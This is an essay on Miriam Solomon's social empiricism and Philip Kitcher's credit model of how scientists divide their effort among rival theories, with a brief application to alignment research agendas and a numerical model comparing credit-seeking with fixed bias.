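# Miriam Solomon's social empiricism: research diversity from biases, compared with credit

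## Why scientists work on different theories at the same time

The philosopher Miriam Solomon developed social empiricism, a theory of scientific rationality, in the 1990s and set it out in a 2001 book of the same name. Most older accounts of good science focus on individuals, holding that a good scientist weighs the evidence without prejudice and that a community does well when its members do. Solomon evaluates the community. She holds that scientists choose between theories under influences such as vivid data, ideology, pride, peer pressure and deference to authority, and that these influences can serve science if they lead different people to back different theories. She calls them decision vectors, a deliberately neutral name, because they affect the direction of a decision. Solomon explains in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001) that a departure from unbiased thinking is in itself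 neither good nor bad for knowledge.

Solomon's theory is one of several answers to a problem that philosophers of science call the division of cognitive labour. They ask how a community comes to distribute its researchers and their work among competing theories or methods, and whether the result is any good. The best-known rival answer is based on credit, meaning recognition for a result and the jobs, prizes and money that follow from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), scientists want colleagues to cite their work as important and as necessary for further progress, and they gain credit to the extent that colleagues think they have contributed to the community's goals. A scientist who joins a crowded line of work must share any eventual credit with many others, so she may do better where few people work. If enough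 of her colleagues reason this way, the community spreads out without anyone planning it or misjudging the evidence.

### How far good reasoning goes

Scientists often have to choose between theories before the evidence settles the matter. When the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in the early twentieth century that the continents drift, rocks and fossils in the southern continents supported him, but the lack of a workable mechanism was a serious objection. Geologists took sides instead of suspending judgement, and a minority kept working on drift until new evidence convinced most geologists in the 1960s.

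Solomon argues that even a clear-headed scientist in this position could establish at most that more than one theory deserves pursuit. She could not work out from the evidence alone whether the weaker theory should get a twentieth of the field's effort or half of it. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola 2015) separates two issues: which distribution of effort would be best, and how a community could reach it. Someone could solve one without solving the other. A funding agency, for example, could know the best split but have no means of bringing it about, and a community could reach a good split by chance without anyone in it recognising it as good.

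Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the difficulty with a fable about eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists had to choose between the phlogiston theory, which held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, which held that it combines with oxygen. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment of Lavoisier's reversed the figures. Every rational chemist in the story accepts the phlogiston theory before noon and follows Lavoisier shortly afterwards, as the news travels. None of them has made a mistake, because they all have the same evidence, judge it by the same standard and choose the theory that ranks higher. But with the evidence so evenly balanced, nobody responsible for chemistry as a whole would have wanted all the chemists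 on one side, before or after noon.

One reason to divide scientists among theories is that each extra person on a single line of work adds less than the one before. Suppose 100 chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods, at most one of which will work. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of working and method B a 30 per cent chance, and about 30 people are enough to get everything a method can yield. If everyone works on A, the community succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If 70 work on A and 30 on B, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, even though everyone agrees that A is more likely to work. But if each method needed all 100 people to yield anything, a split would waste everybody's effort and the whole community should work on A. Kitcher's model has cases of both sorts.

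Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, identifies what was new in this argument. Philosophers already accepted that scientists may reasonably disagree when the evidence is unclear. Kitcher made the stronger claim that a community can want some of its members to work on a theory that all of them could reasonably agree is inferior. His historical example is Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Kitcher accepts that Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out so long, but thinks it did chemistry no harm that he and a few others did.

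### Belief and pursuit

A reader may suspect that the puzzle comes from confusing belief with pursuit. Believing a theory means thinking it true or likely to succeed, and pursuing it means choosing to work on it. A chemist could believe the oxygen theory and still work on phlogiston. Since the community only needs the work spread out, why couldn't everyone believe the best-supported theory while some people work on another?

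Kitcher accepts the distinction, for which he cites the philosopher Larry Laudan, but denies that it removes the difficulty. If a scientist wants true beliefs for herself, she has the same reason to pursue the better-supported theory as to believe it, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her into more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory begins to make sense only when she considers other scientists. She might care that the whole community of scientists, past, present and future, ends up with the truth, and accept that somebody has to work on the weaker theory and that it may be her. Kitcher finds this ideal of the scientist even more bloodless than the one historians and sociologists had already criticised, and he then asks whether baser motives could have the same effect.

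Rueger (1996), in *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, addresses the same two puzzles: how anyone can rationally work on a theory that does not yet meet the usual standards, and how a community can stay diverse if each member rationally works on the best theory. He argues that taking into account the cognitive risk in choosing a theory solves both. He contrasts this with the view, which he finds in Kuhn and Kitcher, that the puzzles show why communities matter to knowledge.

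### What spreads people out

Thomas Kuhn, author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that reasonable people would work on different theories because they weigh the same considerations differently. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five marks of a good theory that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in new findings. Two scientists who accept all five can still disagree, partly because the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred system in the number of circles needed to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions, one per planet against two. It was no simpler in the work needed to compute where a planet would be on a given night, which was the astronomers' job. The criteria also conflict with each other, since a moving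 earth was inconsistent with the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps. Even accuracy alone can support rival theories. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory accounted for the fact that metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and a chemist had to decide which mattered more.

Pirozelli (2019), in *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, puts the idea into symbols. A scientist scores each theory on each criterion, multiplies every score by the weight she gives that criterion, and adds up:

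total for a theory = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …, where the weights sum to 1.

A scientist chooses rationally if she multiplies each theory's score on each criterion by the weight she gives that criterion, and picks the theory with the highest total. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one theory scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for scope, and its rival scores 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and scope 0.3 gets totals of 0.75 and 0.59 and chooses the first theory. Someone with the weights reversed gets 0.55 and 0.71 and chooses the second. Pirozelli traces the difference in weights to the way scientists learn. They learn the criteria from tidied-up textbook examples with an obvious winner, and when a scientist meets a case with good reasons on both sides, she has to extend those lessons using her own research experience, her personality and her life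 outside science.

In the 1970 postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn suggests that differences in how individuals apply shared values may serve functions essential to science. D'Agostino (2005) draws attention to this passage in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*. The "risk-spreading" in the title is the community's hedge against backing only the wrong theory.

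However, Kuhn's answer gives no reason to expect anyone to work on the rival theory when scientists weigh the criteria alike or one theory is ahead on every criterion. Kitcher thinks a community may still want someone working on it in those cases. The philosopher Samir Okasha has raised a different objection, which *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses. Using Kenneth Arrow's theorem, a result first proved about combining voters' preferences, Okasha argues that no rule meeting certain attractive conditions can turn separate rankings by accuracy, simplicity and other criteria into one overall ranking. If he is right, Kuhn conceded too little, because the shared criteria could not settle the choice at all. Adding up weighted scores avoids the result because a score carries more information than a place in a ranking, but it is far from obvious that scientists have such scores.

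Kitcher explains how scientists can pursue different methods even when they agree on the methods' merits. If all the chemists rank the methods alike, each wants the prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will have a better chance if they leave the most promising method, which is crowded, for a less promising one. He adds that perseverance, personal and national loyalties, and devotion to political causes may sometimes help produce this diversity too, so he never treated credit as the only cause.

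According to Rolin, Solomon argued in 1992 that a community of passionate truth-seekers can also divide itself among theories, because people give extra weight to vivid or readily available evidence, and what is readily available differs between scientists. In her 2001 work, Solomon considers a much wider range of influences and denies that an invisible hand arranges them for the best. She argues that in twentieth-century genetics these influences favored one side so heavily that valuable work on the other did not get a proper hearing, and she wants administrators and funders to correct such imbalances.

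Credit and decision vectors are compatible explanations. Solomon recommends targeted grants and prizes to change the distribution of decision vectors, which treats the desire for reward as one vector among many. The dispute is over how much of the diversity credit explains, and whether a community can leave the process to run without intervention. The two accounts also predict different behaviour. If scientists spread out mainly for credit, they should watch which theories their colleagues work on and avoid the crowded ones, and some should admit to working on a theory they consider less likely to succeed. If the spread comes mainly from training, loyalty and familiar data, scientists should mostly believe in the theories they pursue and care much less about how many people already work on them.

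### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is divided into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and account of why it would help. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for instance, try to identify the computations that the internal components of a trained neural network perform. They hope to detect problems, such as deception, that are not apparent from the system's answers. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Under one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers try to define exactly what it means for an agent to have a goal, and under what conditions an agent would keep that goal or accept correction.

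The division of effort matters so much among alignment researchers because they disagree about which of these approaches can work at all. A researcher in agent foundations may think that studying the internals of present networks can never yield a guarantee about much more capable ones, while her critics think her theorems are too remote from the systems companies build. No existing test would settle the argument to everyone's satisfaction, since a method that works on today's systems may fail on later ones.

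Kitcher's chemists face a simpler choice than alignment researchers, because he assumes for simplicity that they all agree on the odds of success and can recognise a right answer when they get one. Without that agreement, it is harder for a researcher to predict which work will earn credit, because colleagues who think her agenda hopeless may not count its results as contributions. Mentors, training and intellectual taste might therefore matter more, as Solomon's account would suggest. That inference is weakened, however, by researchers' need for salaries and grants, since an employer or funder who believes in one agenda can reward work on it whatever the rest of the field thinks.

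## Solomon's theory of decision vectors

Solomon's theory drew on psychology. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge what is likely by rough mental shortcuts, or heuristics. Someone who relies on availability, for instance, thinks something is common if examples come easily to mind. In *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning*, Solomon (1992) used the history of plate tectonics to argue that such shortcuts also play a crucial part in scientists' decisions. She proposed judging the results by a standard that is community-wide, contextual and instrumental, which means asking whether the geologists' choices as a group, in the situation they faced, served the aims of geology.

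The 1992 article concentrates on mental shortcuts, though it already allows for motivation and social structure. In *Social Empiricism* (MIT Press, 2001), Solomon groups all these influences under one heading and describes the pattern they should have in a healthy science.

### Why she gave up the word "bias"

In her 2001 article, Solomon traces the usual idea of good thinking to Francis Bacon, whose *New Organon* (1620) urged readers to clear their minds of "Idols", the prejudices and dogmas that distort understanding. Critical thinking courses still teach much the same ideal, in which a good thinker follows sound methods, makes up her own mind and does not defer to authority. Kuhn and the historians and sociologists who came after him made it hard to believe that scientists work this way, and Solomon describes two reactions. Some people concluded that there can be no standards for scientific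 thinking without unbiased thinkers, a message she finds in *The Golem*, a textbook by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch. Others weakened the ideal, and Solomon likens their position to the old advertisement for Ivory soap, which promised a purity of 99 44/100 per cent. They held that scientists are unbiased enough, or that the evidence becomes overwhelming at the decisive moment, or that criticism from colleagues removes each person's errors.

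Both groups assume that science can be good only if individuals think without bias. Solomon rejects this assumption. She uses the neutral term "decision vector" because "bias" implies that an influence is a fault. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray 2008), which summarizes the book's argument closely before criticizing it, cites page 53, where the term covers any factor that influences the direction of research. These factors include good evidence as well as vanity, so every choice of theory involves decision vectors.

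Solomon judges an influence by its consequences. She counts a scientific practice as rational if it leads to empirical success or truth, whether or not it is logical or objective in the traditional sense (p. 52). Empirical success means correct prediction, explanation of known phenomena, or control of natural processes. She makes it the primary goal of science because successes are "contingent on the world outside the inquirers" (p. 17), so scientists' agreement alone cannot make a prediction correct.

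The desire for fame shows why Solomon wants the neutral term. It can drive one scientist to do more careful work than her rivals and another to commit fraud. She says on page 63 that, for most vectors, whether they help depends on the circumstances and can't be judged from the vector alone.

### Empirical and non-empirical vectors

Solomon divides decision vectors into two kinds (p. 56). Empirical decision vectors are causes of preference for theories with empirical success. All other reasons or causes for choosing a theory are non-empirical decision vectors.

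One of Solomon's examples of an empirical decision vector is the salience of data. A geologist who has measured the rocks herself, or has seen a striking chart at a conference, gives the result more weight than an equally good one that she has only read about. By the older standard this is a mistake, since the strength of evidence doesn't depend on who collected it. Solomon still classes the influence as empirical because a scientist who prefers a theory with salient data is preferring a theory with some data. Another example is a theory's ability to generate novel predictions. A scientist who sees a theory forecast something nobody had looked for may be more impressed than the theory's empirical record warrants, but the theory does have such a record.

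Solomon's examples of non-empirical decision vectors are conservativeness, competitiveness, peer pressure, deference to authority, elegance and simplicity (pp. 57–58). Conservativeness keeps a scientist with the theory she learned first. Competitiveness may lead her to avoid a rival group's theory because it is theirs. Peer pressure and deference to authority lead her to adopt the views of her peers or of authorities, perhaps without examining their grounds. Elegance and simplicity attract her to the form of a theory, and a simple theory may also save her a lot of calculation.

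Solomon classes simplicity, one of Kuhn's five marks of a good theory, with peer pressure as a non-empirical vector. She classes salience, which psychologists treat as a source of error, with successful prediction as an empirical one. Her test is whether an influence can draw someone to a theory that has no empirical success, as elegance can but salient data can't. She therefore says (p. 63) that only empirical vectors always lead to some scientific success, though even they do not typically lead to the most success available. A geologist swayed by salient data, for example, will end up with a theory that explains something, but another theory may explain more.

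Solomon holds that disagreement has many causes, some of them irrational by any traditional standard (p. 68). She thinks Kuhn's view that reasonable people apply shared criteria differently is too simple.

Empirical and non-empirical decision vectors are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose a student accepts a theory because her professor does, and the professor accepts it because of his fieldwork. Her deference is a non-empirical vector, but her acceptance depends indirectly on the fieldwork. Wylie's *A more social epistemology* (2008) introduces a set of commentaries on the book in which the philosophers Clough and Richardson question the distinction or the analysis that Solomon builds on it.

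### When disagreement serves a science

Solomon wants scientists to divide their effort when competing theories have different empirical successes and none of them has all the successes available in the field. She then sets conditions, on pages 77, 95, 117 and 118, for a good division:

1. Each theory that scientists pursue has some empirical success.
2. Empirical decision vectors favour the theories in proportion to their empirical successes.
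3. Non-empirical decision vectors are equal in number for each of the theories.

Suppose theory A has six empirical successes and theory B has two. Nine empirical vectors favour A and three favour B, which matches the ratio of successes, and four non-empirical vectors favour each theory. This community meets all the conditions. Then a powerful professor takes up A, A comes to suit a government's ideology, and an editor who believes in A takes over the best journal. A now has seven non-empirical vectors and B has four, so the community no longer meets the third condition, although nobody has made a new observation and the empirical vectors have not changed.

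The natural explanation for requiring proportion for empirical vectors but equality for non-empirical ones is that non-empirical influences are not evidence of how well a theory has done, so they should give no theory an advantage, and any difference in attention should come from the empirical record. But adding the same number of vectors to both sides brings the totals closer to an even split, and the more that are added, the closer they come. In the example, A has 75 per cent of the successes but only 65 per cent of the vectors, 13 to B's 7. Solomon's rule therefore protects the weaker theory more than strict proportion would, provided that effort roughly follows the number of vectors.

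Solomon warns that an equal distribution of decision vectors is not the same as an equal distribution of labour. Even when two theories have the same successes, an equal number of vectors could leave them with very different numbers of researchers. Peer pressure in a large discipline may move a thousand people and loyalty to a small institute may move twelve, but each counts as one vector. A community could thus satisfy all the conditions with nearly everyone on one side. Solomon therefore isn't committed to the implausible view that rival theories deserve equal numbers of researchers. But a rule about the number of vectors secures fair attention only if the vectors are of roughly comparable strength, and anyone who applies the rule to a real dispute has to make some assumption about that.

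The first condition also raises a difficulty about new theories. Solomon says that scientists should not pursue a theory without any empirical success (p. 95), but a theory usually gains its first success because somebody has already worked on it. Her broad definition of success removes much of this difficulty, since a new theory that explains something already known has a success as soon as it is proposed. The condition rules out only theories that so far explain and predict nothing, however promising they look. Kitcher's chemists could work on a method with no results yet, because they divide their effort by each method's chance of working in future, and that chance can still be good. Solomon's condition relies on existing successes, which scientists can check, but it gives no weight to promise alone.

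In *Norms of Epistemic Diversity*, Solomon (2006) calls diversity a blunt epistemic tool and argues that a field typically has several adequate ways to diversify. She does not claim that the conditions pick out a single best division of researchers. She rejects both highly directive approaches and the laissez-faire view that communities should let diversity take its course. On this view, a funder can tell that a field is badly lopsided without being able to say whether the neglected theory should have a fifth of the researchers or a third.

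### When agreement is good, and when it should end

Solomon's standard for consensus is stricter than her standard for dissent. She holds that consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in a domain of inquiry (p. 119). If a rival can explain even one thing that the leading theory cannot, some people should still work on the rival.

Solomon does not require individuals to become impartial at this point. In her account of plate tectonics, geologists went on overrating the evidence closest to them, but by then the theory had successes in every branch of geology, so their different biases all led them to the same choice. These successes were necessary for agreement but not sufficient. Visual presentations at conferences and a bandwagon effect also led geologists to accept the theory.

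By the same standard, a community should give up a consensus when a new theory achieves an empirical success that the accepted theory lacks. The accepted theory then no longer has all the empirical successes, so the conditions for dissent are met again. The new theory deserves attention in proportion to its successes, even if the accepted theory remains far ahead.

Quantum mechanics is a useful test of the standard. By about 1930 most physicists had adopted what became known as the Copenhagen interpretation, which holds that the outcomes of quantum events are fundamentally a matter of chance. James Cushing, whose 1994 book Solomon draws on, argued that this was a historical accident. Causal theories, in which underlying causes fix the outcomes, were already possible, but physicists looked to the authority of Copenhagen, the intellectual climate in Germany between the wars was unconventional,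 and Louis de Broglie had made his causal theory weaker than it needed to be. When David Bohm later produced a satisfactory one, Wolfgang Pauli dismissed it on religious grounds, and Albert Einstein objected because it allowed distant events to influence each other. Anti-Communist feeling also worked against it, since communists favoured causal theories.

Nearly all the decision vectors favored the Copenhagen interpretation, but Solomon thinks the consensus was probably harmless. Causal theories currently have no empirical content that the Copenhagen interpretation lacks, so physics lost no empirical success by neglecting them. She calls the case unusual and says quantum mechanics was lucky. She admits that people who care which interpretation is true, such as Cushing, will think the outcome was bad. They disagree with her about whether empirical success is the right measure of what science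 achieves.

The case also shows a weakness in the standard. Whether one theory has all the available successes is judged from the successes on record, which depend on who was working on what. If a community puts too little work into a rival theory early on, that theory may later have no successes. Solomon is aware of this danger. She thinks the decision vectors in genetics were badly skewed, and she remarks that nobody knows how much valuable research scientists never did. But her condition for consensus cannot detect such a loss by itself. To guard against it, one would need to know that the earlier period of disagreement had met the conditions for dissent.

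Naomi Oreskes (2008), in *The devil is in the (historical) details*, argues that Solomon's standard for appropriate consensus is too high. She says that arguably no theory in the history of science has met it, including plate tectonics, Solomon's model case. Solomon can accept much of this because, as Wylie summarises her, appropriate consensus is a rare limiting case of inquiry and is not desirable for its own sake. But if Oreskes is right about plate tectonics, Solomon has no clear example left of a consensus that met her own standard.

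Oreskes also complains that Solomon celebrates dissent without considering how people have used it as a political weapon, for example to cast doubt on global warming or the link between tobacco and cancer. Solomon's conditions offer some protection. A dissenting theory needs an empirical success of its own, and deserves attention only in proportion to its successes. Industry money is a non-empirical vector, and a great deal of it on one side is the kind of imbalance she wants corrected. Her demanding rule for consensus is more of a problem. Some non-smokers develop lung cancer, so a company's lawyer could argue that the case against smoking lacked some of the successes in its domain and that agreement was premature. A proportional rule would give the lawyer very little support, but it may be enough for him to say that scientists disagree.

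### Credit and the invisible hand

Solomon denies that there is an invisible hand (pp. 67, 95), but this is not a rejection of the credit account. Her decision vectors include competitiveness and the desire for fame, and one of her examples has the structure that credit theorists describe, in which researchers leave a crowded line of work for one where they might stand out. French biologists, she says, took up research outside the dominant American approach to genetics partly to make themselves heard and for the chance of a special national success.

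Solomon could respond to the claim that credit explains most of the spread by pointing to the number of other vectors she finds in each case. This response is weak without some measure of their strength, because one strong motive may outweigh ten minor ones.

Solomon has a stronger case against the claim that credit can produce a good spread without outside help, which Kitcher showed to be possible in a simple model. If crowding corrected every imbalance, the shortage of people on the neglected side of genetics should have drawn newcomers to it. A credit theorist can reply that a scientist earns credit only if colleagues recognise her result. Solomon reports that geneticists took many years to absorb Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes, so an ambitious young geneticist would have had good reason to stay away. This reply explains the shortage, but it also concedes Solomon's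 point that the desire for credit is not enough. When most of a field thinks a line of work is misguided, scientists who want recognition will avoid it, so the desire for credit will deepen the imbalance.

Solomon's remedies reflect these mixed motives. She recommends targeted grants and prizes, which depend on scientists caring about reward. She also recommends conferences and visual aids, which make neglected evidence more vivid, and efforts to make marginal approaches more ideologically appealing. She must think that many scientists would not respond to money and recognition alone.

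### What individual scientists owe

Solomon asks little of individual scientists. According to Rolin and Wray, who cite pages 150 and 151, her one guideline is that scientists should work with theories that have some empirical success. Scientists need not make an overall impartial assessment of the evidence, and they may be as proud, loyal or competitive as they like. Responsibility for the result lies instead with the people who make science policy.

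Rolin and Wray first criticize the argument for this permissiveness. Solomon shows that non-empirical vectors sometimes help science by spreading researchers across different theories, and she concludes that a theory of good science should not discourage these vectors in individuals. But this conclusion would follow only if non-empirical vectors always helped, which she denies.

This criticism of the inference is correct, but there is a better argument. Whether a scientist's stubbornness does good depends on how many others are stubborn and in which direction, which she usually cannot know. A general rule against stubbornness would remove the useful kind along with the harmful kind, so it might be better to leave individuals alone and correct the overall pattern from above. This argument needs only the comparative premise that doing so gives better results than disciplining individuals, which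 Solomon has not established and Rolin and Wray have not refuted.

A scientist who commits fraud while working on a successful theory seems to satisfy Solomon's one guideline for individuals, which concerns the choice of theory. Surely she would condemn him, and with reason, because a fabricated result is not an empirical success and it corrupts the record used to assess theories under her conditions. But then individuals also owe the community at least honesty about their results, so her single guideline is incomplete.

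Rolin and Wray want to add much more. They adopt the philosopher Michael Williams's idea of a defence commitment, under which a person may hold a view without first producing evidence for it, much as a court presumes a defendant innocent. But she has a duty to defend or revise the view once someone challenges it with an appropriate argument. This duty also covers non-empirical reasons. A scientist who prefers a theory because it is simple can explain why simplicity matters, and should if asked. If she cannot defend some of her reasons, she should consider what other theories would account for the same successes.

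They defend the duty on practical grounds. A community that only spreads its members over several theories may become fragmented and stagnant. Challenges prompt scientists to look for new evidence or repair their theories, and a scientist who feels no obligation to answer them may lose the motive to do either. The argument also draws on an example from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that researchers on human behaviour often assumed that conduct divides into masculine and feminine types. The assumption led them to look for differences between men and women and pay less attention to variation among individuals. A non-empirical influence had shaped what counted as evidence, and only people willing to examine such assumptions would have noticed this.

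The practical argument is strong, and Solomon could accept most of it without giving up her theory. Rolin and Wray do not ask scientists to get rid of non-empirical vectors. They agree that such vectors sometimes do good by distributing effort, and scientists can answer their critics conscientiously and remain as biased as before. The two positions conflict mainly over what should happen when scientists have no answer. If they had to drop every preference they could not justify, they might converge on the theory that is easiest to defend, and the community would lose the diversity that all three philosophers value. Rolin and Wray require them only to consider alternatives, which is much less of a threat to that diversity.

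Rolin and Wray also blur the difference between belief and pursuit when they apply the duty to say that a scientist must explain why she works with one successful theory and not another. Williams's idea concerns what a person may believe or accept, whereas Solomon's guideline concerns what a scientist works on. The explanations she could offer differ in the two cases, since the fact that hardly anyone else is working on a theory doesn't support believing it but may be an excellent reason to pursue it.

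Rolin and Wray's deeper objection is that a community cannot be responsible if none of its members is. They doubt that anyone would call a field rational if everyone in it accepted a hypothesis that no one could defend. Supposing that rationality emerges anyway would mean appealing to an invisible hand, which Solomon refuses to do. They consider a possible counterexample from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a ship's crew brings a vessel into harbour though no one aboard has all the relevant knowledge. They reply that the crew succeeds because each member is responsible for a part.

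Solomon holds that the scientific community as a whole selected plate tectonics for its universal successes, though no individual did. This sounds like the view Rolin and Wray find absurd, but each of her geologists could point to real evidence, from his own measurements or his own branch of the subject, even though none weighed all of it impartially. Rolin and Wray are therefore right that some individual competence has to be present, and Solomon can still hold that nobody needs to make the overall judgement. Her 2001 article leaves room for this, since she says that she is not endorsing sloppy thinking and that people can keep their preference for clear thought, but that clear thought is not enough.

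Solomon's *Responses to critics* appeared in a 2008 issue of *Perspectives on Science* with commentaries by Clough, Richardson, Oreskes and Longino, which Wylie introduced. Rolin and Wray were not part of that exchange. Their paper came out the same year in *Science Studies*, so the best material for answering them is in Solomon's earlier work. That work supports a stronger reply about individuals than about policy.

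### What funders can see

Solomon gives the main responsibility to people who fund and administer science, but Rolin and Wray doubt that they can fulfil it. Scientists usually report at least some of their empirical reasons but seldom their non-empirical ones. Those with ties to an industry or a religious group may try to hide them. Historians struggle to uncover such influences long after the event. In the book, Solomon identifies the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle* as a decision vector in Darwin's acceptance of natural selection, and Rolin and Wray ask what a policy maker could do about such a factor during a dispute. Solomon concedes on page 151 that identifying decision vectors is one of the most difficult challenges her theory faces.

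They add that policy makers have decision vectors too. If individual scientists are unreliable judges, there is no obvious reason to think policy makers are better.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Solomon needs officials to see the field differently from scientists, not to be less biased than them. Someone who allocates money across a whole discipline may notice that one approach gets almost none of it, while a researcher inside the dominant approach has little reason to notice. However, officials who built their careers in the dominant approach, or who take advice from its leaders, may overlook the same things its researchers do, and then they would not correct the imbalance.

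The harder challenge is that funders may not need decision vectors. Rolin and Wray point out that an official who wants to keep dissent alive can look for theories with empirical successes but little support, and fund them. Ordinary empiricism justifies that policy. Solomon unintentionally supports their point in her article, because a targeted grant for a neglected theory requires no knowledge of why scientists neglect it.

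Knowledge of the vectors can help in choosing a better remedy. If scientists avoid a theory because the data are obscure or far away, a well-designed conference may help more than a prize. If they avoid it because nobody will hire its supporters, a conference will achieve little, but new posts may achieve a lot. A rough diagnosis is enough for this, which fits Solomon's later view of diversity as a blunt tool, since a funder with several acceptable targets doesn't need an exact count. The drawback for the theory is that the third condition, equal non-empirical vectors for every theory, becomes more a standard for historians looking back than a rule anyone could follow at the time. Rolin and Wray suggest that policy makers use indicators they can observe. They say that scientists' gender or ethnic background may in some circumstances serve as a proxy for differences in perspective, though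 neither guarantees any.

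## Credit and bias compared in one simple model

Solomon denies that there is an invisible hand in science, but Kitcher supports the idea with a small mathematical model. In his model, scientists who care only about winning a prize divide themselves between two methods, under some conditions nearly as well as a wise planner would divide them. The model can also represent Solomon's alternative, because a method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, not on why they do. We can replace the prize-seekers with people whose training attaches them to one method, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

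### How the model works

Kitcher's chemists can study their molecule with X-rays, which is the likelier method, or they can guess and build physical models. Each method has a return function, which gives the chance that the method succeeds if n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody does, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling p, the chance of success with unlimited labour. One function that behaves this way is

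P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Each newcomer closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the current chance and the ceiling, so each adds less than the one before.

Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances. This sum is highest when the last person on each method adds the same amount, because otherwise the community would gain by moving somebody. For N people and two methods, A and B, with the same k, this gives

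best number on A = (kN + ln pA − ln pB) / 2k.

It is better to put some people on the weaker method whenever ln pA − ln pB is less than kN. This condition is likely to hold if the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly to extra people, or the two methods' prospects are not too far apart.

A scientist who wants only the prize considers her own chance of winning it, which is the method's chance divided by the number of people on it, as in a lottery where each person holds one ticket. If n people work on A and m on B, someone on A gains by moving to B when

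PB(m + 1)/(m + 1) > PA(n)/n.

The extra 1 is the scientist herself. Scientists stop moving once none of them can improve her chance by switching. Rolin reports that Kitcher, in a 1993 book that develops the argument, calls scientists who seek only truth epistemically "pure" and those who also seek credit "sullied", and argues that a sullied community is likely to be more efficient.

One objection is that real scientists don't know these probabilities. Kitcher replies that philosophers make the same kind of idealisation when they give theories exact degrees of support. Working scientists do have a rough sense of when a method has too many people working on it, or too few to make progress.

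### One hundred scientists

The figures that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real science. Take again the 100 chemists, with ceilings of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, but let the returns tail off gradually instead of stopping at about 30 people, with k = 1/20:

PA(n) = 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and PB(m) = 0.3(1 − e^(−m/20)).

The table gives the results for these ceilings, and then for a case in which B's ceiling rises to 0.4.

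| How the scientists choose | A/B split, B's ceiling 0.3 | Chance of success | A/B split, B's ceiling 0.4 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the likelier method | 100/0 | 0.596 | 100/0 | 0.596 |
| A planner picks the best split | 57/43 | 0.830 | 54/46 | 0.920 |
| Everyone seeks credit | 72/28 | 0.810 | 63/37 | 0.911 |
| Bias draws 43% to B | 57/43 | 0.830 | 57/43 | 0.919 |
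| Bias draws 5% to B | 95/5 | 0.661 | 95/5 | 0.683 |
| Bias draws 90% to B | 10/90 | 0.533 | 10/90 | 0.632 |

Credit-seekers do much better than people who all take the likelier method, and come close to the planner. At 72/28 each scientist has about a 0.0081 chance of the prize whichever method she uses, so nobody gains by switching. Kitcher's shortcut of dividing people in proportion to the ceilings would give 67/33 here, but he notes that it holds only when returns level off early enough. Here, 28 people on B have reached only three quarters of its ceiling, which makes B less attractive than the shortcut implies.

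Credit-seekers don't reach the best split because each compares her own chances of winning the prize on A and on B, while the community benefits only from what she adds to its chance of success. The 72nd person on A adds about 0.0008 to that chance. Her own chance of the prize is 0.0081, about ten times as large, and most of it comes from lowering the chances of the other 71. If she moved to B, she would add 0.0036 to the community's chance, but her own would fall to 0.0079, so she stays.

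This matters more when the weaker method is very unlikely to succeed. If B's ceiling were 0.1, the best split would still put 32 people on B, but no credit-seeker would go there. Alone on B, she would have a 0.0049 chance of the prize, against 0.0060 as one of 100 people on A. With these return functions, no credit-seeker works on B until its ceiling passes about 0.12, whereas the community would gain from having at least one person there once the ceiling passes about 0.004. Kitcher excludes such cases by requiring that the weaker method not be too weak, but they are the cases in which a community most needs somebody eccentric enough to work on it.

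### A fixed bias instead of credit

Suppose that the scientists ignore both the prize and one another. A fixed share work on B because they trained on it or because its results are more vivid to them, and the rest work on A. If the share happens to be 43 per cent, the community does as well as the planner and slightly better than the credit-seekers. If it is 5 per cent, the community gains little from B. If it is 90 per cent, the chance of success is 0.533, which is lower than if everyone had chosen the likelier method.

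A biased community does better than credit if between 29 and 58 per cent of its members work on B, and worse than unanimity only if more than 86 per cent do. If every share were equally likely, its average chance of success would be about 0.72, compared with 0.81 for credit and 0.596 for unanimity. It therefore needs some luck to beat credit, but not a great deal. The width of the range from 29 to 58 per cent gives some support to Solomon's claim that a field usually has several adequate ways to diversify. But there's no particular reason why training should put a science inside that range, and students who learn from the people already in a field will tend to reproduce whatever split it has.

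Credit and bias differ more when circumstances change. If a new instrument raises B's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.4, nine credit-seekers leave A, and the chance of success rises to 0.911. It would have been 0.885 if all 100 had stayed put. Researchers with a fixed bias do not move. This makes almost no difference to the chance of success when 43 per cent are already on B, but when only 5 per cent are, the chance is 0.683.

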